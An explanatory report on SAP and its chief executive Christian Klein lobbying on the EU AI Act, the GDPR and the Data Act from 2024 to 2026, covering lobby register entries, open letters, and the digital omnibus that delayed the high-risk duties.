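# SAP's push for lighter EU AI rules, 2024–2025

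## SAP's position under the AI Act and its stated lobbying aims

SAP is a German software company based in Walldorf with more than 100,000 employees. Other companies use its programs to keep their accounts, pay suppliers, plan production and manage staff. It describes itself as the world's leading provider of business applications and "Business AI". During 2024 and 2025, SAP and its chief executive, Christian Klein, asked the European Union to loosen, clarify or postpone several of its rules on AI and data. The most important of these rules is the AI Act, the 2024 EU regulation that sets duties for AI systems and models according to their risk. How much the Act costs SAP depends on what its AI features do and who made the models they run on.

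Most of SAP's customers now rent its software over the internet. In the first nine months of 2025, the company earned €15.1 billion from cloud software and platforms. Of this, €13.3 billion came from a suite that, according to SAP's *Quarterly Report* (2025), combines finance, spending, supply chain, core human resources, commerce and AI. SAP's most visible AI product is Joule, an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks inside SAP's programs in response to typed requests in ordinary language. In May 2025, SAP announced that Joule would also coordinate AI agents in finance, purchasing, human resources, supply chains and customer service (SAP, 2025). These agents are programs that complete multi-step work on their own. Hiring is also a growing part of the business, and in 2025 SAP completed its purchase of the recruitment software maker SmartRecruiters.

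SAP builds its AI features largely on language models that other companies trained, and adds its customers' business data and some models of its own. For most of its AI products, it therefore stands between a supplier and a customer that also have duties under the AI Act.

### How the AI Act works

Most duties under the AI Act depend on what a system is for. The Act bans a few practices outright, including the use of software to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety purposes. It allows companies to sell and use high-risk systems only under strict conditions. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, promotion, dismissal and judging individuals' creditworthiness. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products also counts as high-risk. Some other systems carry only transparency duties. Chatbot makers, for instance, must ensure that people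 know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Almost all other systems have no specific duties.

SAP's products fall on several of these levels. A feature that matches invoices to orders is subject to almost no obligations. Joule, as a conversational assistant, falls under the transparency rules. A credit-scoring tool is high-risk if it scores consumers but not if it scores companies, because the high-risk list covers only natural persons. SAP's human resources software is the most exposed, because the list covers task allocation and performance evaluation as well as hiring.

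The Act also divides duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market; a deployer uses a system in its own work. SAP is usually the provider and its customer the deployer, which is why *Was gilt ab 2. August für Joule-Nutzer nach KI-Verordnung?* (Dobler, 2026) covers the customers' own duties when they use Joule. Providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many tasks and go into many products, have separate duties that apply whatever the model is used for.

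The original timetable spread these rules over three years. BVDW's *AI Act* (2024), a timeline by a German digital industry association, starts with publication on 12 July 2024 and entry into force on 1 August 2024. The bans followed on 2 February 2025. Codes of practice for model providers were due by 2 May 2025, and the duties for new GPAI models began on 2 August 2025. Most remaining provisions, including those on hiring software, were to apply from 2 August 2026. High-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery, had until 2 August 2027, as did GPAI models on the market before August 2025. SAP thus had two years from entry into force to prepare its hiring features, though an amendment of July 2026 moved the high-risk dates.

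### One hiring feature, three companies

Suppose a model maker licenses a large language model to SAP. SAP uses the model to build a feature that reads job applications and ranks candidates, and a manufacturer uses that feature to fill a vacancy.

The model maker is the provider of a GPAI model. It must write technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. It must also give companies like SAP enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, along with the type and origin of the training data. If the model is among the most powerful (the Act presumes this above 10²⁵ computing operations in training), its maker must also test it for large-scale dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. None of these duties is specific to hiring, and the model maker need not know that anyone is using the model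 to rank job applicants.

SAP is the provider of a high-risk system. The Act does let some systems off when they do only narrow or preparatory work, but that exception never covers a system that profiles people, and a ranking of candidates by their suitability does so. SAP must therefore:

- run a risk management process for as long as the feature is in use, and check the data it trains and tests the feature with for bias;
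- design the feature so that it records events automatically and a person can oversee and overrule it;
- reach suitable levels of accuracy and security, and write instructions that tell the employer about the feature's limits;
- document all of this, assess the feature against the Act's requirements, and enter it in an EU database before selling it;
- monitor the feature after the sale and report serious incidents.

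Providers of hiring software carry out the assessment themselves, without an outside inspector. This costs less than certifying a medical device, for example.

The manufacturer is the deployer. It must follow SAP's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority for it, and keep the feature's records for at least six months. Before using the feature, it must inform its workers' representatives and the employees it will affect. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, and a rejected applicant may have a right to an explanation of the system's role.

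SAP has the most duties of the three, and it must meet them with a component it did not make. It must vouch for the accuracy of a ranking that depends on a model whose training data it has never seen. It can test the finished feature, and the Act obliges its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that SAP needs. But if the supplier releases a new version of the model, SAP has to test again, and a substantial change requires a new assessment. SAP must repeat this work, which mostly takes staff and time, for every high-risk feature in its catalogue. Fines are a more remote concern, but breaches of the high-risk duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three percent of SAP's 2025 cloud revenue alone, which was €21.02 billion, is about €630 million.

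If the manufacturer turned a general assistant that SAP had not intended for recruitment into a tool for ranking applicants, the manufacturer would itself become the provider of a high-risk system, with the same duties SAP has when it provides one. This gives software companies a reason to define an assistant's intended purpose narrowly and customers a reason to read that definition.

Two older laws apply to the same feature. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs any use of personal data, such as a candidate's CV. It requires a legal basis, limits decisions made by software alone, and leaves enforcement to national data protection authorities. The Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, gives users of connected devices a right to the data these produce, regulates data sharing between businesses, and obliges sellers of cloud software, including SAP, to let customers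 switch to a competitor. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) treats the AI Act as a continuation of this line of digital laws.

The AI Act and the GDPR do overlap awkwardly in places. Checking whether a ranking disadvantages applicants of a certain ethnic origin requires data on ethnic origin, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The AI Act allows providers to use such data to correct bias if they meet a series of conditions, and a company then has to comply with both laws.

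### What SAP entered in the lobby register

Companies that lobby the German parliament or federal government must join a public register, the Lobbyregister. Since a reform in March 2024, they must also name the specific laws they want to influence. SAP's general entry, the Lobbyregister's *SAP SE* (2024), had no item on the AI Act in February 2024. The first appeared on 28 June 2024, probably because of the new reporting duty rather than a new interest in the Act. SAP had already discussed the Act by video in September 2023 with a member of the cabinet of Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market.

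SAP made two requests in that first item, the Lobbyregister's *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024). It wanted Germany to remove uncertainties about how the AI Act fits with the GDPR and the Data Act, and to implement the Act "1:1", with no additional duties. SAP did not name any provision it found unclear or ask for a delay or weaker rules.

The wording was the same seven months later in the 27 January 2025 version of the Lobbyregister's *SAP SE* (2025), but it had a new title and a reference to a ministry draft of 4 December 2024 for a German implementing law. The version of 18 February 2025 (Lobbyregister, *SAP SE*, 2025) is much longer. SAP kept its requests for coherence and a 1:1 implementation, and added calls for a risk-based approach and a sensible division of responsibility between providers of AI systems, their users and the providers of "foundation models", an older term for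 what the Act calls GPAI models. It also asked for sensible requirements for the model providers and clear definitions of the scope of the rules. SAP therefore changed the text between those two dates, most likely on 17 or 18 February, when it was also rewriting its item on the Data Act.

The new text closely fits the hiring example. A company responsible for a feature built on someone else's model benefits when the model's maker has to do more documentation and testing, and when the customer is responsible for how it uses the result. This does not show that SAP wanted strict rules for model makers, because SAP did not say whether "sensible" meant more duties or fewer.

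SAP's request also does not fit the law it is filed under. The AI Act is an EU regulation that applies directly in Germany, so a German statute cannot move duties from SAP to a model maker. It can settle who supervises and by what procedure, as does the bill that the German cabinet adopted on 10 February 2026. According to *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), a summary by the German AI association KI Bundesverband, the bill makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, the central authority, but leaves financial AI to the financial supervisor and fields such as education to 16 state authorities. Companies that want to test a system under real conditions may go ahead if they hear nothing within 30 days. SAP's wish for an implementation without extras is relevant to such a bill, but its wish for a different division of responsibility makes sense only as a message to a government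 that also votes on EU law in Brussels.

SAP linked its item to the new bill in 2026 and left the February 2025 text as it was, and in September 2026 that text still stood. (A separate item on the digital omnibus, the European Commission's package of November 2025 to amend several digital laws, describes the package without making a demand.)

SAP went much further on the Data Act. In January 2025 it had asked only for a practical implementation with no additional duties. On 17 February, seven months before the law began to apply, it called for "suspension, revision or abolition" in the Lobbyregister's *Data Act der Europäischen Union* (2025), and singled out the rules on switching between cloud services and on data sharing between businesses. It removed the word "abolition" about a day later. By February 2026 it had also dropped the demand for suspension and was asking for revision or clarification,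 according to the Lobbyregister's *SAP SE* (2026). SAP did not ask for the AI Act to be suspended or repealed in any of these versions.

### Money, staff and memberships

SAP must also declare what it spends on federal lobbying in Germany. The September 2026 version of the Lobbyregister's *SAP SE* (2026) contains the most recent figures.

| Year | Declared spending in Germany | Staff, as full-time posts |
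|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.20–2.21 million | 31–40 employees (headcount only) |
| 2023 | €1.97–1.98 million | 4.46 |
| 2024 | €1.44–1.45 million | 3.60 |
| 2025 | €1.59–1.60 million | 2.98 |

Spending rose by about a tenth in 2025 but remained more than a quarter below its 2022 level. The sums cover everything SAP lobbies on, from working hours to energy, so they show only the most it could have spent on AI. The 2.98 posts are divided among many people. The September 2026 version lists 29 people who lobby for SAP, including Klein, and most can spend only a small part of their time on it. One of them, Mario Brandenburg, was parliamentary state secretary in the federal research ministry until November 2024.

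The Brussels figures are older. LobbyFacts' *SAP* (2024), a web page that republishes data from the EU's lobbying register, lists costs of €400,000 to €499,999 for 2023 and eight lobbyists, equivalent to 7.25 full-time staff. That was more staff time than SAP declared in Germany for the same year, at roughly a quarter of the cost, which suggests that the two registers count expenses differently. The page also lists 44 meetings with commissioners, their cabinets or directors-general since November 2014. That count excludes meetings with lower-ranking officials, who do much of the drafting.

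SAP also pays for membership in associations that represent its industry. The September 2026 version lists 49 memberships, one of them twice. They include the digital associations Bitkom and eco, the engineering association VDMA, the American Chamber of Commerce in Germany, and business forums close to the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the Greens. In Brussels, SAP belonged to DIGITALEUROPE, the main European association of technology companies, and to the European Round Table for Industry, a group of heads of large companies. These bodies publish their own positions on the AI Act, which can go further than anything SAP has signed.

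## The open letter of September 2024 and Klein's case against regulating technology

Christian Klein signed an open letter on AI, published on 19 September 2024, as "CEO of SAP SE". Meta coordinated the letter, which ran as an advertisement in the Financial Times, according to MediaPost's *Criteo, Ericsson, Meta, Others Sign Open Letter To EU On AI Regulation*. The full text, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, lists 49 names. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the heads of Ericsson, Spotify and thyssenkrupp, as well as university researchers, trade associations, small start-ups and the marketing chief of Prada.

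### What the signatories asked for

The signatories argued that Europe had become less competitive and less innovative than other regions, and that inconsistent decisions by its regulators could make it miss the AI era too. They said Europeans stood to lose two kinds of model. Open models are free for anyone to download, modify and build on, so a hospital or company can run one on its own computers without sending its data elsewhere. Multimodal models work across text, images and speech. The signatories expected the most advanced open models to add "hundreds of billions of euros" to the European economy, but gave no source for the figure.

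The signatories blamed the data protection authorities for creating "huge uncertainty about what kinds of data can be used to train AI models". They said companies would invest tens of billions of euros in AI for Europeans only if the rules were clear and consistently applied. They also warned that without European data, the next open models would not understand European knowledge, culture or languages.

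The signatories made two requests. The first was about procedure: they wanted "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear decisions under EU data regulations". The second was that those decisions allow the use of European data in AI training. Regulators who quickly and unanimously prohibited such training would have met the first request but not the second. The signatories asked for "a modern interpretation" of the GDPR that would still respect its underlying values, not for a new law.

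More than one version of the letter circulated. heise's *Open letter* quotes a sentence predicting that Meta's AI assistant would be the most used in the world by the end of the year, and Social Media Today quotes a passage without the words about a modern interpretation. The text with the 49 names contains neither the sentence nor the shorter passage, so it is uncertain which wording Klein approved, though every version is about data protection.

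The letter, which had 49 signatories, never mentions the AI Act. It names the GDPR twice and blames the authorities that enforce it for applying it inconsistently. No authority had yet had the chance to apply the AI Act inconsistently, because it had entered into force only seven weeks earlier and its first bans were still more than four months away.

Some headlines presented the letter as criticism of AI regulation. Capacity Media's *Meta, Ericsson, SAP warn EU AI Act may hinder innovation and competitiveness* made it sound like an attack on the Act, although the article is mostly about training data. RTÉ's *Tech companies warn over EU AI regulation* was vaguer, and the cases it lists are all privacy cases. But heise stated that the criticism was not directed at the AI Act, and the news agency AFP, in Fortune's *Spotify, Meta and others blast EU's decision-making on AI and data privacy*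 (2024), traced it to recent decisions under the GDPR. The phrase "regulatory certainty on AI" in the letter's own title made it easy to mistake the letter for an attack on the Act. The mistake matters for SAP because it signed the AI Pact, the Commission's set of voluntary pledges to prepare for the Act, that same month.

### The dispute over Europeans' posts

A dispute over Meta's training data lay behind the letter. The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. The company can ask people for consent. It can also rely on a "legitimate interest", which requires no consent, but then it must have a real and lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Those people can object.

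Meta chose legitimate interest as its legal basis. In March 2024 it told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, that it planned to train its language model on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. GRIP's *Meta pauses AI development plans in Europe after privacy complaints* reports that before the planned start on 26 June, noyb, a privacy group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints in 11 countries. According to *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation* (Meyer, 2024), the activists' two main objections were that Meta had no secure legal basis, and that it could not take posts people had written years ago to keep in touch with friends and reuse them for an unrelated purpose.

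Meta paused the plan in June. According to heise, the DPC had prohibited the training, but in its statement of 14 June the DPC welcomed Meta's decision to pause, which it said followed "intensive engagement" between the two (DPC, 2024). In July Meta announced that it would also withhold its upcoming multimodal models from the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment.

Meta thought it was being singled out. In *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, Fratta (2024) argued on Meta's behalf that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data, and that Meta was more open about it and offered easier controls. noyb answered that Meta could ask its users for consent, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Meta's AI Arriving in Europe*. Regulators were pursuing other companies too. X had also stopped training on Europeans' personal data, and a week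 before the letter the DPC opened an inquiry into one of Google's models.

The other companies' behaviour weakens the letter's warning that Europeans would lose access to new technology. As Meyer reports, X and Microsoft's LinkedIn kept offering their AI in Europe without training it on European users' data. Meta argued that a model with no grasp of local idioms and culture was not worth launching. It may have been right about quality, but it made that decision itself rather than on a regulator's orders.

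Meta had the most to gain from the letter. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* notes that open models and multimodal models were both priorities for the company, and a decision allowing the use of European training data would have let its stalled plan go ahead. This does not make the complaint false. Schrems, whose group had brought the cases, told Meyer that the signatories were "absolutely right that there are conflicting views" among the authorities. He added that some official guidelines reflected no understanding of how language models work, and called the criticism "somewhat legitimate". He agreed that the authorities were inconsistent, but did not accept that Meta could use the posts without asking.

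The European Commission replied that it was increasing its support for AI innovation. It also said it expected the incoming justice commissioner to make sure data protection law served both law enforcement and commercial needs, according to OODA Loop. A commissioner can propose changes to the GDPR but cannot tell the data protection authorities how to apply it, because the law makes them independent.

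### SAP's possible interest

Klein's signature is harder to explain, since SAP runs no social network and had not paused any training of this kind. SAP did have a commercial link to Meta, which it presented as one of its AI partners in June 2024 (SAP, 2024). It planned to use Meta's open model Llama 3 to write scripts for its analytics software, and it was adding Meta's models to its "generative AI hub", where developers choose a model for SAP applications. A Llama that handled German or Polish better would have improved SAP's products at little cost, and a multimodal Llama that Meta withheld from the EU would have been awkward for a supplier with many European customers.

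That is an inference, since neither the letter nor SAP's announcement connects the two. SAP was also not dependent on Meta. The same announcement lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI as partners or suppliers of models. Klein may also have signed for the general reason that other industrial signatories gave. When Meyer asked Ericsson what problems the rules were causing it, the company declined to comment and pointed to a post by its chief executive about Europe lagging behind the US, China and India.

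The letter overlaps only loosely with SAP's request in Berlin for clarity about the awkward fit between the AI Act and the GDPR. The letter is about several authorities interpreting a single law differently.

### "Regulate the outcome"

About twelve days after the letter, Klein made a broader argument in his own name in a Financial Times interview during a visit to Silicon Valley. Digi.no's *SAP-sjefen advarer EU mot overregulering av KI* (2024) reported the interview on 1 October. Thakur's *SAP Chief warns EU against over-regulating Artificial Intelligence* quotes Klein as saying he is "totally against regulating the technology". He argued that Europe's competitiveness would suffer if he could test his AI models better in California, and that European companies would be at a "massive disadvantage" if Europe restricted the use of data for new AI while the US allowed it. His alternative was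 to "regulate the outcome".

The interview was milder than the headlines about it. Klein said that "the right discussion" was already under way in Europe, about how to regulate the effects of AI on businesses and users. His warning about data was conditional, and he does not mention the AI Act in any of the quoted sentences. The passages on the Act, and on Meta and Apple holding back products, are the newspaper's own words.

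Three weeks later he repeated the argument on television, this time on behalf of Europe's start-ups. He asked how they could compete with start-ups in China, the rest of Asia and the US if Europe regulated the technology itself. He also accepted that AI has to produce the right outcome "for the employees, for the society", according to NBC DFW's *SAP boss warns against regulating AI*.

Much of the AI Act already works roughly as Klein proposed, since its high-risk duties depend on what a system is for. If "outcome" means the area of life a system affects, Klein was asking for something the EU had adopted months before.

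However, Klein may have meant something stricter, that the law should regulate only outcomes. The Act regulates uses, so SAP must document and test a hiring feature before it has harmed any applicant. Under a law that regulated only outcomes, SAP could build the feature as it liked and would be penalised only if the ranking turned out to discriminate. That would be cheaper for careful companies, but discrimination would be hard to prove. A rejected applicant rarely knows how the software ranked the others, and the records that could show it exist only if someone had to keep them. Klein did not say whether he wanted the law to regulate uses or only outcomes.

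Klein's principle does conflict with the Act's rules for GPAI models, which regulate technology in his sense because they apply however a model is used. But these rules hardly burdened SAP. Klein told the Financial Times that SAP, which was investing €2 billion a year in AI, had no need for research on frontier models, the most capable ones. The duties fall on SAP's suppliers, which must also pass on information that SAP needs. If Europe regulated only outcomes, more of the responsibility would rest with the companies closest to them, SAP and its customers. By February 2025, SAP was asking in its lobby register entry for "sensible" requirements for GPAI model providers, which is hard to reconcile with wanting no requirements at all.

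The comparison with the US is also weaker for the AI Act than for the GDPR. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests under real conditions, so it mostly does not stop SAP from trying out a model in Walldorf. It also binds American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU. A European start-up is still at a disadvantage, because it usually has to meet the rules in its first market, while a Californian one can grow at home before it deals with them. The GDPR, by contrast, applies during development whenever personal data are involved. Klein's point about data, which the letter also made, is therefore the better-founded part of his case.

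### What became of the training question

The authorities had begun working on a common answer before the letter appeared. On 4 September 2024, Ireland's DPC asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, for a formal opinion on AI models. In its request, the DPC conceded the signatories' main point, that the authorities had no harmonised position.

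The board adopted its answer, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (EDPB, 2024), on 17 December, three months after the letter. It accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for developing and using AI models, provided the company passes the three-part test of interest, necessity and balance. It also said that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, which national authorities must judge case by case. The signatories got common criteria fairly quickly, but no general permission and no guarantee that two authorities would reach the same decision.

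One part of the opinion affects SAP more directly than anything in the letter. A company that deploys another developer's model that still contains personal data should have made an appropriate check that the developer did not build it unlawfully. How thorough the check must be depends on the risks of the use. Companies that build products on other companies' models therefore have to look into the models' origins under the GDPR as well as the AI Act.

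Meta revised its plan after the opinion and resumed training on 27 May 2025. Six days earlier, DPC (2025) had listed Meta's changes, which included clearer notices to users, a simpler objection form, a longer notice period and measures to filter and de-identify the data. Private posts remained excluded, and the DPC required Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked. ICLE's *Meta Is About to Start AI Training on Public EU User Data* noted that week that it was still unclear whether other authorities and the courts would follow the Irish regulator's approach. The Hamburg authority took separate action.

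The Commission went further than the signatories had asked. In November 2025 it proposed changing the GDPR itself as part of the digital omnibus. The member states agreed on their version on 21 October 2026. Its new Article 88bis would allow companies to process personal data for developing and operating AI on the basis of a legitimate interest. Many providers already rely on that basis, but its legality is disputed, and the article would settle the question, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). People would keep their right to object. The member states rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

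Schrems, who had half agreed with the letter, calls the new article a "digital expropriation". His group, noyb, argues in *AI* (2026) that the text adds no real safeguards and would mostly help large American companies, because few European ones have comparable data or capital. This is nearly the opposite of the letter's promise that such training would be "for the benefit of Europeans". noyb also counts Germany among the article's supporters, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, together with Austria and Estonia, voted against the member states' position as a whole. The German objections Rudl describes mainly concern cookies.

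None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and it can begin negotiating with the member states and the Commission only after that.

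## Klein's 2025 calls to revise the rules, and the digital omnibus

By the summer of 2025, companies' complaints had spread from data protection to the AI Act itself. The GPAI duties were weeks away, and the technical standards meant to spell out the high-risk duties were late. IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, estimated that companies would have a year at best to learn what compliance meant and achieve it. Klein entered this debate in mid-July, when he and Roland Busch, chief executive of the German industrial group Siemens, gave a joint interview to the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung.

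### Who said what in the July interview

In two news reports that presented the interview as a joint attack on the AI Act, all the quoted criticism of the Act is Busch's. Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* reports that both men urged the EU to revise the Act and other overlapping rules, and Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* makes the same claim in its headline. Busch called the Act one of the key reasons Europe was falling behind, complained that EU rules on data and AI were complex and sometimes contradictory, and described the Data Act as "toxic" for digital business models.

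osna.fm's *EU AI Rules Need a Reboot, Say Tech Giants* reports that Klein warned against copying the United States, where the Stargate project is building computing infrastructure for large language models. It also reports him saying that SAP had not seen any customer's AI project held up by a lack of data centre capacity. SAP is well placed to know this about its own customers, who mostly use AI inside business software, but Klein's observation does not cover companies that train large models, which need far more computing power.

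Business Today also quotes Klein as saying, "We need to reform data access rules first." osna.fm attributes that argument to Busch, and Techzine attributes it to both men. Klein had said similar things about data in 2024 and may well have agreed, but the words may not be his. Even if they are, he was asking for changes to data law, not the AI Act.

Busch had the stronger reason to attack the Data Act's rules on connected devices, because Siemens makes much connected industrial equipment. SAP is more exposed to the rules on switching between cloud services. Both chief executives had already backed an appeal by DIGITALEUROPE (2023) in May 2023 to rethink the draft law, although Klein's own comment began by welcoming the draft's objectives.

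### The delay letter that SAP did not sign

Busch also said in the interview that he had not signed a recent company letter asking the Commission to pause the rules because he thought it did not go far enough. He saw no point in a pause if the same law, or a stricter version, would apply later, and wanted substantive changes in the meantime.

He almost certainly meant "Stop the Clock", a letter from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies led by the investment firm General Catalyst. The signatories asked for a two-year delay of both the high-risk duties and the GPAI duties, which were then a month away. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and wanted the EU to use the delay to simplify the rules. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* dates the letter to 3 July 2025 and counts nearly 50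 chief executives.

SAP was not among the signatories. Neither SAP nor Klein is on the list of 50 organisations in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*, or on the list of 58 names that the initiative later published. Siemens is also absent from both lists, though they include Siemens Energy, a separate company. Business Today names Alphabet and Meta as signatories, and Techzine makes a similar claim about Google and Meta, but none of them is on either list. Other European software companies signed, including Dassault Systèmes, Celonis and Personio. Personio sells human resources software, so it faces much the same high-risk duties as SAP.

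Why SAP stayed out is unclear. Klein may have agreed with Busch that a delay was not enough. SAP may also have been reluctant to demand a delay because it had promised, through the AI Pact, to prepare early for the law.

The Commission refused at first. On 4 July its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said "there is no stop the clock", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, had said she would decide by the end of August whether to pause if the standards were not ready. On 9 July, 52 experts, academics and organisations wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay or reopening of the Act. One of them, the digital rights network EDRi, argued that the Commission should enforce people's "hard-won legal protections" instead of unravelling them.

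### Klein's other requests

Klein did ask the EU to delay a different law, the Data Act. He signed a letter in which chief executives asked for it to be postponed and simplified, though it is unclear whether he signed before or after the July interview. SAP had made a similar request in the German lobby register in February 2025, when it called for the Data Act to be suspended or revised.

In December 2025, at the Reuters NEXT conference, Klein called for a unified European market and lighter regulation. A unified market would help SAP in a way that delaying the law could not, because after a delay, a company selling the same software in every member state would still have to satisfy 27 national authorities that might read the law differently.

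Klein does not appear to have publicly asked for a delay of the AI Act in 2025. According to reports of the July interview, he and Busch wanted the Act revised. The demand to postpone it came from "Stop the Clock" and trade associations.

### The omnibus proposal

The Commission changed course within five months. On 19 November 2025 it published the digital omnibus, part of a programme to cut companies' administrative burdens by at least 25 percent by the end of 2029, according to the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025). One bill in the package dealt with the AI Act alone, and another covered the GDPR, the Data Act and other laws.

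Under the AI bill, the start of the high-risk duties would depend on the missing standards. *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes two steps. The Commission would first confirm that standards, or substitutes such as its own guidelines, were available. The duties would begin six months later for stand-alone high-risk systems such as hiring software, and twelve months later for high-risk AI in regulated products. If the standards never arrived, the duties would begin anyway on fixed final dates.

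SAP registered the package as a lobbying topic in Germany on 26 February 2026. SAP's entry in the Lobbyregister, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), says the package concerns "in particular" the AI Act, the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. SAP took no position on the delay and left out the Data Act, for which it already had a separate entry in which it asked for much more.

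Bitkom, one of the associations SAP belongs to, was far more specific. Its February 2026 *Position Paper on the Digital Omnibus Package* called for a fixed 24-month delay for all high-risk duties. Bitkom disliked the Commission's mechanism because companies could not plan around a date that the Commission might trigger on its own. It also wanted "low-risk and organisational uses" removed from the list of high-risk uses. That change could have mattered more to SAP than any delay, because much of what its human resources software does is organisational.

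### The seven companies' letter of May 2026

The member states and the European Parliament then had to agree on the bill, and by late April 2026 their talks had stalled. In early May, Klein, Busch and the chief executives of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral AI and Nokia published a joint appeal, *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*. They wrote that European companies faced "stifling, unnecessarily complex and often overlapping rules", and that Europe was still debating regulation while others had moved on to using AI in machines and robots. They wanted digital rules to work as "agile guardrails rather than rigid, detailed requirements". Much of the appeal is about other matters, such as merger law and capital markets.

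The seven do not name the AI Act or ask for a delay, although the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI had all signed "Stop the Clock" ten months earlier. European Business Magazine's *Europe's Top Tech CEOs Warn Brussels* nevertheless reported that the seven were demanding a simpler AI Act. Their most concrete request is for the "contractual freedom" to set up data spaces, protect intellectual property and build industrial AI. This request is closer to the subject of the Data Act, which limits what companies can agree about sharing data, than to that of the AI Act.

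The wish for guardrails instead of detailed requirements is also hard to reconcile with the industry's main argument for a delay. Bitkom wanted more time because companies needed standards that worked as "blueprints and checklists", which are themselves very detailed requirements. A company can reasonably want a short law supported by detailed standards, but it then needs those standards before the law applies. The seven chief executives did not mention standards of that kind.

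Germany's TÜV Association, which represents testing and certification companies, took the opposite side in the same few days. According to heise's *Wake-up call from industry*, it defended the AI Act's horizontal approach, which applies one set of rules to high-risk AI in all kinds of products. It warned that separate rules for each sector would leave gaps and create a new patchwork, and that Europe would lose the chance to set a global benchmark for trustworthy AI. Its members earn money from inspections, so they have an interest in strict rules. Still, the patchwork argument should carry some weight with SAP, which sells to almost every industry and has itself complained about inconsistent rules.

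### The law and its new dates

The negotiators reached a deal in May, and the resulting law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties for hiring software would have begun. The table combines CMS's account of the proposal with the final dates in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and a comparison by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

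| Duties | Original start | Proposal of November 2025 | Law since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards or substitutes were available, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after standards or substitutes were available, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
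| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

Lawmakers dropped the link to the standards and kept the Commission's final dates. Bitkom got its fixed timetable, but with delays of 16 and 12 months instead of 24. The GPAI duties, which "Stop the Clock" had also sought to postpone, began on schedule in August 2025.

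Despite the delay, the transparency duties applied to SAP's Joule from 2 August 2026, as Dobler pointed out to the company's customers a few days before that date.

For high-risk products, however, the effect of the delay can last longer than 16 months. The AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change them substantially. Bitkom had asked the EU to state in the law itself that this exemption covers every further copy of the same type and model. A hiring feature that SAP sells before December 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design stays much the same. That may not be long, since cloud software changes all the time and a new underlying model could count as a substantial change.

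### Were the missing standards a good reason?

In the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers justify the change by saying that the late standards and member states' delay in setting up authorities and assessment procedures had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Official EU standards are voluntary, but the law presumes that a company following one meets the corresponding requirement. Without a standard, SAP would have to decide for itself what level of accuracy is suitable for a ranking of job applicants, and would learn only from a regulator or a court whether it had chosen correctly. Bitkom expected up to 35 standards for the high-risk duties and estimated that each would take 12 months or more to implement. The 12-month figure comes from a 2025 article whose first author, Robert Kilian, signed "Stop the Clock" for the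 German AI Association, so the estimate is not neutral. But even if companies needed only half that time, they could not have been ready by August 2026, because the standards did not yet exist.

So the case for some delay was good. It was stronger for small companies than for SAP, which has the lawyers and engineers to work from the text of the Act and assesses its own hiring software without waiting for an outside inspector. It also justified a delay only until companies had had time to apply the standards. The Commission's mechanism at least followed that logic. With fixed dates, companies will face the same problem in December 2027 if the standards are late again, and if the standards come early, part of the delay will have been technically unnecessary.

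The people the rules protect bear the cost. An employer that uses SAP's software to rank applicants now has until December 2027 before the AI Act obliges it to tell them so. (The GDPR and discrimination law apply in the meantime.)

### What SAP got

SAP's AI Act requests in the Lobbyregister were about coherence and the division of duties. None of the changes White & Case lists moves duties from SAP to its suppliers or customers. SAP will still have to do the same work on a ranking feature, but later.

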